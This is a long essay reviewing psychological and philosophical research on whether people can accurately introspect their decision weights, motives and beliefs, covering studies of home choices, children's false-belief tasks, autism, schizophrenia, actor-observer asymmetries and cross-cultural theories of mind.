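Suppose a woman choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen. A is then worth 0.75 to her and B is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.575, so she should take A. If she had given both attributes a weight of 0.5, A would be worth 0.5 and B 0.75, and she should take B. So we can learn a little about her weights from one choice. A computer can use 100 choices to find the weights that fit them best.

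Some people instead consider only one attribute. Others give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or note only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts, and found that only 40% of participants used the full method. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked people down for failing to report weights they never used.

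The reported weights were close to the fitted ones. The average correlation within a person was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. The reported and fitted weights differed by only 0.12 to 0.21 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation alone could be misleading, because someone who reported exactly double her real weights would still get a perfect 1.

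About half of the people choosing between homes used only one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding these people lowered the average correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their whole method, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. The group's average prediction for the method was almost exactly right.

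### Whether they beat an observer

These results could still fit Nisbett and Wilson's view. Nisbett and Wilson had already noticed that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different factors, and argued that such people remember the rules they were taught. Everyone knows that size and location are reasons to rent a home, so shared theories might produce fairly accurate reports here too.

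Morris and colleagues therefore showed each of several hundred observers all the choices one earlier participant had made, and paid them for working out that person's weights and method. These observers were harder to outdo than Nisbett and Wilson's, who had only a brief description of the situation. The original participants still reported their own weights and methods more accurately than the observers did, although nobody paid them for accuracy.

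| | Participants' average correlation | Observers' average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | about 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 |

So people knew something about their choices that observers couldn't infer from watching them. This counts against the strong version of Bem's theory, in which a person learns about her own attitudes just as an onlooker would. It also distinguishes people from the robot's side module, whose only evidence was the laser's behaviour.

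This doesn't prove that people can observe themselves weighing things up. A woman might know that she has always hated noisy streets and infer that she gave traffic a high weight. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in age or other demographics. The second point is weak, since two women of the same age and background may feel very differently about traffic.

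Carruthers can also accept the result. A participant who hears herself think "too small" forty times has good evidence about her weights that the observer lacks, even if she must interpret her inner speech to use it.

Morris and colleagues asked people for their weights only after they had chosen. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a useful control, asking people before they see the options. If these earlier answers predicted people's choices as well as the later answers did, the later answers might not depend on people having observed themselves choose.

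*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) also found that people described their own motives better than observers could. It compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes, including good outcomes for others, with what their choices revealed. The two were strongly correlated across five experiments with 2,191 people. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), a paper on whether language models can describe how they decide, mentions another recent study in which people accurately reported how much weight they gave different factors in their choices.

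### Which parts of a choice people can report

People were most accurate in conditions that made accuracy easy. A table listed every attribute that mattered, they had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the experimenters had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. None of the attributes listed was like the position of the stockings. Morris and colleagues accept that people may know less about influences that are not listed for them.

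People may find it hard to state exact weights even with the considerations in front of them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with people who had decided which of two patients should get a kidney. Many said that weighing the patients' features best described what they had done, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought hospitals should decide. The reasons they gave for individual decisions seemed to show more about how they chose than their general descriptions did.

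People seem to know something even about influences that don't look like reasons, such as the order of the options or an irrelevant number, which should be the hardest to report. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, put 727 people through tasks that produce 11 well-known biases, including anchoring, and then asked whether and how each had affected them. The correlation between what people reported and how much the biases had affected them was between 0.3 and 0.45. That is well above zero, but people's reports accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in the biases' effects. Some of the agreement may also come from shared beliefs about which biases affect people, so here too it would help to know how well observers could guess. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*,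 report that people can introspect three classic visual biases, which most researchers had assumed was impossible.

People may also know what they disliked but be wrong about why they disliked it. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being friendly and half saw him being cold and intolerant. His accent was the same in both films, but most students who saw the cold version found it irritating. They said the accent had made them like him less, when his coldness had made them dislike the accent. They were probably telling the truth about how the accent sounded to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) draws the same distinction between reporting a quality we perceived and identifying the cues that led us to perceive it.

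People may also misreport their reasons because they want to feel good about themselves. In the experiments on motives, people whose concern for others fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared. The results about homes may not apply to reasons for giving to charity or leaving a husband, because people's self-respect doesn't depend on how much weight they give to kitchens.

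### Whether the values came first

An accurate report of a weight doesn't show how long the person has had it. Participants in the study of homes did ten practice trials and then 100 real ones. As in the Dutch experiment with the coloured accounts, a participant could have settled on a rule at the start, such as going by size, and then reported it perfectly. The many participants who used a single attribute may have done this, since a simple rule makes a long, repetitive task much easier. Such a participant would have constructed her preference during the study, but she would still be right that she had it and that it guided her choices. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that people might weigh the same attributes differently when they are actually looking for somewhere to live.

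The experiments on motives show even more clearly that people can accurately report a preference they haven't held for long. When the experimenters changed how much people cared about others' outcomes, people's reports changed to match, even though the new preferences were only a few minutes old.

If a woman said how much weight she gave each feature of a home, and her answers predicted her choices a month later, she would have known what mattered to her before she saw any homes. This would be true even if, as Nisbett and Wilson could say, she had applied a theory about herself rather than introspected. Such knowledge is closer to what people mean by having values than an accurate account of a choice they have just made.

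## Whether people explain themselves as they explain others

Participants in the study of homes described what had guided their choices better than observers did. Perhaps they only had better evidence about themselves, as Carruthers would say, but others think people can know their own minds in a way they can't know anyone else's. Bostock needs people to use one model to explain both themselves and others, and that model to have evolved for predicting other people. If so, children should learn to ascribe beliefs to themselves and to others at about the same age, a disorder that damages one ability should damage the other, and people everywhere should have the model.

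### The chocolate and the crayons

In the standard false-belief task, a child hears that a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look when he comes back. Four- and five-year-olds often say the cupboard, but three-year-olds typically say the drawer. To answer correctly, the child has to predict what Maxi will do from his belief about where the chocolate is, which the child knows is false.

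Another version also tests what children know about their own beliefs. An experimenter shows a child a crayon box, and the child says it contains crayons. He opens it to reveal candles, closes it again and asks what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. He then asks what the child thought was in it before he opened it. Many three-year-olds answer "candles" to both questions, although they said "crayons" a minute earlier.

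In *How we know our minds*, Gopnik (1993) used results like these to argue that adults are wrong to think they know their own minds directly. Three-year-olds make similar mistakes about what they have just thought and about what others think. They improve at both at about four, when they begin to understand that a mind can misrepresent the world. Gopnik thinks children develop a theory of how minds work, much as scientists develop theories, and apply it to everyone, including themselves. As in Bostock's account, people use the same model for themselves and others, but in Gopnik's account they learn it as children.

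Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies of false belief. They compared 117 groups of children asked about their own earlier beliefs with 118 groups asked similar questions about another person. The two sets did equally well, and the youngest children's scores were almost identical.

Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, found a small difference that this comparison had missed. He combined a larger number of studies, took into account how many children each had tested, and checked the result on 1,231 children from his own laboratory. The youngest three-year-olds did better on the question about themselves, while the older four-year-olds did better on the question about somebody else. In his own sample, mostly four-year-olds, 55% were right about the other person and 52% about themselves. Sobel calculated that an experiment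 with 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds would detect the pattern only about one time in ten, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

He suggests that the youngest children may have some privileged access to their own minds, and that the question about themselves later becomes a test of memory. Once a child has changed her mind about the box, she has to reconstruct what she thought before, and what she now knows interferes. If he is right, the older children's mistakes don't show that they lacked access to their beliefs when they held them. The task can't test whether they had that access, because a child who knows that a belief is false no longer holds it.

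Sobel also cites a 2017 study in which two- and three-year-olds were more likely to say they didn't know something than to say another person didn't know it. This could mean children notice their own ignorance before they notice other people's. But "I don't know" is a convenient way to avoid answering, so children may learn to say it before they understand much about knowledge.

### A monitor for one's own mind

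The philosophers Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose that people have a separate mechanism for detecting their own mental states, which needs no theory of how minds work. If a woman believes that the shop is shut, the mechanism copies this belief, adds "I believe that" to the front and stores the result as a new belief. It detects her desires and intentions in a similar way.

This mechanism only detects mental states. Nichols and Stich think that when the woman works out that she walked to the shop because she wanted ice cream, she uses the same theory of mind she would use to explain a stranger's walk. They can therefore accept the results of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which people's mistakes were mostly about what had caused their judgements, not about what they currently thought or felt.

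If the mechanism starts working early in life, young children should often know their own mental states before they know other people's. Nichols and Stich collected several such comparisons in three-year-olds.

| What the child had to say | About herself | About someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person knows what is in a box | Did well | Did significantly worse |
| What the person is or was pretending | Nearly always right | Wrong 90% of the time |
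| Whether a drawing of a turtle looks upside down from the person's seat | 75% right | 33–50% right |
| How the person found out what was in a drawer | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |

They explain the last row by saying that finding the source of a belief requires reasoning, so children need their theory of mind for both questions.

The other comparisons are less equal than they look. To describe her own view of the turtle from the other seat, a child only had to remember what she had seen there. To describe someone else's view, she had to work out how the turtle would look from a seat she had never sat in. In the tasks on pretending, she had to remember her own pretence that an empty glass held orange juice, but for other people she had to say what several television characters on a bench were thinking about while they pretended to be on an aeroplane. She can also find out whether she knows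 what is in a box by trying to name it.

Carruthers argues that evidence from childhood can't settle this debate, and these cases suggest why. He accepts that people have direct access to what they see and imagine, so he can expect children to do better on questions about how a turtle looks to them than on questions about how it looks to someone else.

The crayon box result is harder for Nichols and Stich to explain, because their mechanism should have recorded that the child believed there were crayons inside. They reply that she has a weak memory of that belief, and that her immature theory of mind overrides it, leading her to conclude that she must have believed what is true. Some independent evidence supports this reply. In an experiment by Tim German and Alan Leslie, children hid a biscuit, somebody moved it, and the children then looked for it in the wrong place. Some watched a video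 of their own search, while others watched another child make the same mistake. Those who saw themselves were much more likely to say that the searcher had held a false belief.

The reminder helped children more with their own beliefs than with another child's. Nichols and Stich would expect this if the children had a memory to revive. But a child may also remember hiding the biscuit and being surprised that it had gone, and she could use those memories to interpret herself.

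### Autism and schizophrenia

A more direct way to test whether there are two mechanisms is to look for people in whom only one works. Nichols and Stich think that autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind but can monitor their own mental states normally, and that the reverse is true of some people with schizophrenia.

In a 1985 study, autistic children with an average age of about 12 typically failed a false-belief task, whereas children with Down's syndrome typically passed. Uta Frith and Francesca Happé concluded that autistic people might know as little about their own minds as about other people's. They supported this with an experiment in which three adults with Asperger's syndrome, which doctors now consider a form of autism, carried a beeper and wrote down whatever was in their minds when it went off.

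Nichols and Stich read the same experiment as evidence for their view. One of the men, Robert, reported trying to figure out why a new key didn't work while picturing the levers moving inside the lock. Another, Nelson, reported picturing an old woman he had seen struggling to cross the road and feeling sympathy for her. The experimenters had expected all three men to have trouble describing their inner lives. Only Peter couldn't describe his when the beeper prompted him, and he could still discuss his current experience in an interview.

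Peter also did worst of the three on the tests of theory of mind, as we would expect if people used the same ability to understand themselves as they use to understand others, although three men are too few to establish a pattern. Nichols and Stich explain it by comparing Peter to someone with no interest in birds who walks through a forest and fails to mention a rare one. The walker could have seen the bird if somebody had pointed it out.

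Carruthers has a good reply to the evidence from autism. All three men could pass simple theory-of-mind tests, so they could have been interpreting themselves. Robert and Nelson mostly described images, which he thinks people can access directly anyway. Nichols and Stich also quote memoirs in which autistic adults recall what they wanted or thought as small children, before they could reliably ascribe beliefs to others. One woman remembered deciding that screaming was the only way to tell her mother that she didn't want to wear a hat. But an adult who has learned to interpret people may remember only the screaming and infer the reasoning later.

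Some people with schizophrenia feel that somebody else is controlling their movements or putting thoughts into their heads. One patient described watching their own hand reach for a comb and feeling like a puppet on cosmic strings. The neuroscientist Christopher Frith first suggested that such patients can't monitor their own intentions, and later that they have a more general problem with theory of mind. But he and Rhiannon Corcoran found that patients with these symptoms answered theory-of-mind questions quite well. Nichols and Stich conclude that the patients can still read other minds, but that the mechanism for monitoring their own is faulty.

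Carruthers thinks the fault lies in patients' evidence about themselves. When someone moves her arm, her brain normally predicts how the movement will feel. If the prediction fails, the movement feels as though it came from outside, and she may conclude, even with an intact theory of mind, that someone else is moving her. The same could happen with her inner speech. This explains why patients credit their actions to other people, whereas a broken monitor would more naturally leave them not knowing what they intended.

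Nichols and Stich also cite another study with beepers, in which one patient could describe his experience only until his symptoms appeared. A second patient, who had symptoms throughout, never managed the task. But people with acute symptoms of schizophrenia find many things difficult, so these patients may have failed for some reason other than a lack of self-knowledge. Neither condition clearly separates self-knowledge from knowledge of others.

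### Actors and observers

Adults explain their own behaviour differently from other people's, but not in the way psychologists long believed. In 1972 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people attribute their own actions to the situation and other people's actions to their personalities. A man might say that he shouted because he was under pressure, but that his colleague shouted because she is bad-tempered. Textbooks have treated this as an established fact, but an analysis of 173 studies, cited in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007), found an average difference close to zero. People favoured the situation when explaining their own bad outcomes, but did the opposite with good ones. This suggests that they were protecting their reputations, as Kurzban's press secretary would.

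Malle and colleagues think the contrast between person and situation was the wrong one to study, and distinguish instead between reasons and causal histories. If Kim doesn't vote because she thinks none of the candidates is trustworthy, that belief is her reason. If someone says Kim didn't vote because she is lazy or comes from an apolitical family, that is a causal history, which explains how she came to have her reasons. Kim presumably didn't treat her laziness as a reason not to vote.

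In six studies, Malle and colleagues found three differences between explanations of one's own deliberate actions and explanations of other people's:

- People cite reasons more often for their own actions, and causal histories more often for other people's.
- When they give reasons, they mention beliefs more often for themselves and desires more often for others.
- They are more likely to state their own beliefs as plain facts. A woman says that she went to a café because it has the best cappuccino, while her friend says that she went because she thinks it does.

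People therefore use the same kinds of explanation for themselves and others, but in different proportions, perhaps simply because they know more about their own thinking. Malle and colleagues found initial evidence that the differences depend on what observers know, whether they were present, and how explainers want the person to look. A single model could produce all three differences if people had more information about themselves and cared more about looking reasonable.

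These findings still fit poorly with Bostock's view that the model of beliefs and desires evolved for predicting rivals. If it did, it is odd that people cite reasons more often when explaining their own actions, and upbringing or character more often when explaining other people's.

The woman may also know her belief about the cappuccino without a monitor or self-interpretation. When asked whether she believes the café has the best cappuccino, she can think about the coffee and answer yes if she concludes that it does. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Robert Gordon proposed that people normally report their beliefs this way. Nichols and Stich object that the method doesn't work for other attitudes. A woman can't find out whether she hopes her team won yesterday by asking whether it won. She might ask whether a win would be good, but people can want things they consider bad, so the method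 is a much better explanation of how people know their beliefs than of how they know their desires.

In *People believe they have more free will than others*, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2010) found that participants thought their own pasts and futures were less predictable in advance than those of their peers. Participants also saw more possible paths, both good and bad, in their own futures. They thought their own future behaviour depended more on their intentions and desires, and their peers' behaviour more on things like personality and history.

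If people predicted themselves the way they predict others, they should think themselves at least as predictable, because they have more information about themselves. One explanation for why they don't is that people aren't usually trying to predict themselves. A woman who is wondering whether to change jobs sees two possibilities because she hasn't yet decided between them, while a friend may have guessed months ago what she will do. This fits Moran's distinction between finding out what one's attitude is and making up one's mind. The example doesn't show that she sees herself more accurately than her friend does, since the friend may well be right.

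A commentary on Cushman's theory raises the question of why people rationalise their own actions differently from those of others, which is hard for Cushman to answer. If people invent reasons to learn from instincts and norms, seeing a stranger jump back from a snake should be nearly as useful to them as jumping back themselves, and they should interpret both jumps in the same way. Dana's leniency towards herself over the cashier's money makes more sense if she invents reasons to protect her reputation or self-image, because she has no need to protect a stranger's.

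### What people say about minds and what they expect others to do

Most of these participants came from Western countries. The psychologist Angeline Lillard argued in *Ethnopsychologies* (1998), a review of anthropological and psychological research, that scholars had mistaken the European and American way of explaining behaviour for a universal one. In some societies, people explain behaviour less by what is going on inside a person and more by her circumstances, her relationships or the influence of spirits.

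Joan Miller's 1984 comparison of Americans with Hindus in India supports this view. American adults more often explained behaviour by people's general dispositions, while Indian adults more often explained it by the context. The youngest children, who were eight, differed much less, so people had apparently learned these habits of explanation as they grew up. But a disposition such as generosity isn't a belief or a desire, and someone who says that a man lent money because his cousin asked him to still assumes that the man heard the request and wanted to help, even though the explanation doesn't mention his beliefs or desires.

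In 2008 the anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey drew attention to a more radical case. In many Pacific societies, people say that it is impossible, or at least very difficult, to know what others think or feel. Taken literally, this would mean that they don't use a theory of mind or don't trust it, but it may instead be a rule about what one may say. Somebody who refuses to guess aloud why her neighbour left the village may be respecting his right to speak for himself, and may still expect him back when his crops are ready. To know whether she ascribes beliefs and desires to him, we would have to look at what she expects him to do as well as what she is willing to say.

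A child can pass the false-belief task by pointing to where someone will look. Wellman and colleagues included Baka children, from a hunter-gatherer society in Africa, and Quechua-speaking children in Peru. In both groups, performance improved with age much as it does elsewhere. This suggests that the capacity to understand false beliefs evolved, or at least that children acquire it under very different kinds of upbringing.

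However, children in some places pass earlier than in others. Wellman and colleagues estimated that at an age when 50% of answers are correct in the United States, 69% are correct in Australia and 40% in Japan. Evidence conflicts in Samoa, where people traditionally avoid speculating about what others think. Tara Callaghan and colleagues reported in 2005 that most five-year-olds passed there and in four other countries, but in 2013 Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble found that most Samoan children didn't pass until about eight. Deaf children whose hearing parents can't sign fluently also pass much later than deaf children who grow up with fluent signers. So children seem to learn much about minds from conversation.

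Bostock could accept this, because people may have evolved to learn such a model easily, as they learn a language. But the false-belief task supports only a modest part of the essay's claim. A child who knows where Maxi will look thinks that he wants the chocolate and is wrong about where it is. She needn't think that he has stable values or maximises anything, or have any particular view of herself.

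### Divided souls and lists of wishes

Many older descriptions of the mind don't give a person a single set of values. In the *Republic*, Plato divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. He argues that a thirsty man who refuses to drink must have at least two parts, because one thing can't both pursue and reject the same drink in the same respect. He also tells of Leontius, who notices corpses by the road, wants to look at them and is disgusted with himself. Eventually he runs up to them, cursing his eyes. In the New Testament, Paul complains that he does the evil he doesn't want to do.

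A commenter on *Why Do I Think I Have Values?* dated the idea of human values to the middle of the 20th century. The commenter pointed out that even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote that pain and pleasure govern mankind and didn't mention human values. Bostock asked whether the commenter meant that the utilitarian idea of values was new, or the idea that people pursue things rationally, and doubted that the second was new.

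Plato supports Bostock's doubt in one respect. In his account, each part of the soul wants something, and reason works out what would be best for the whole. He explains behaviour by desires, as people do now, but thinks those desires have more than one source. Paul does the same when he says what he wants and finds that something else in him is stronger. Their writing is evidence against the claim that people naturally see themselves as having one consistent set of values, but not against the claim that people explain themselves by what they want. We know much less about how their contemporaries explained everyday actions, such as a trip to the market, because few people wrote about them.

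The reader who described having only a fuzzy list of wishes made a similar objection about people today. He suggested that most people may not be trying to maximise anything most of the time. They may occasionally reason about a particular goal and otherwise leave things to more basic processes. He thought a rational being trying to make sense of others that looked like itself might well come up with Bostock's theory, even if those others were much less rational.

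This is a good objection to the idea that people see themselves as literal maximisers. It is weaker against the idea that they see themselves as having stable values, because some wishes last. A woman's wish to see a film may disappear by Friday, while her wish for her son to be happy lasts all her life. The objection doesn't count against the belief-and-desire picture at all, because someone who describes himself by a list of wishes is describing himself by what he wants. Bostock and the reader both seem to be generalising largely from their own cases, and members of a forum that discusses utility functions are probably not typical.
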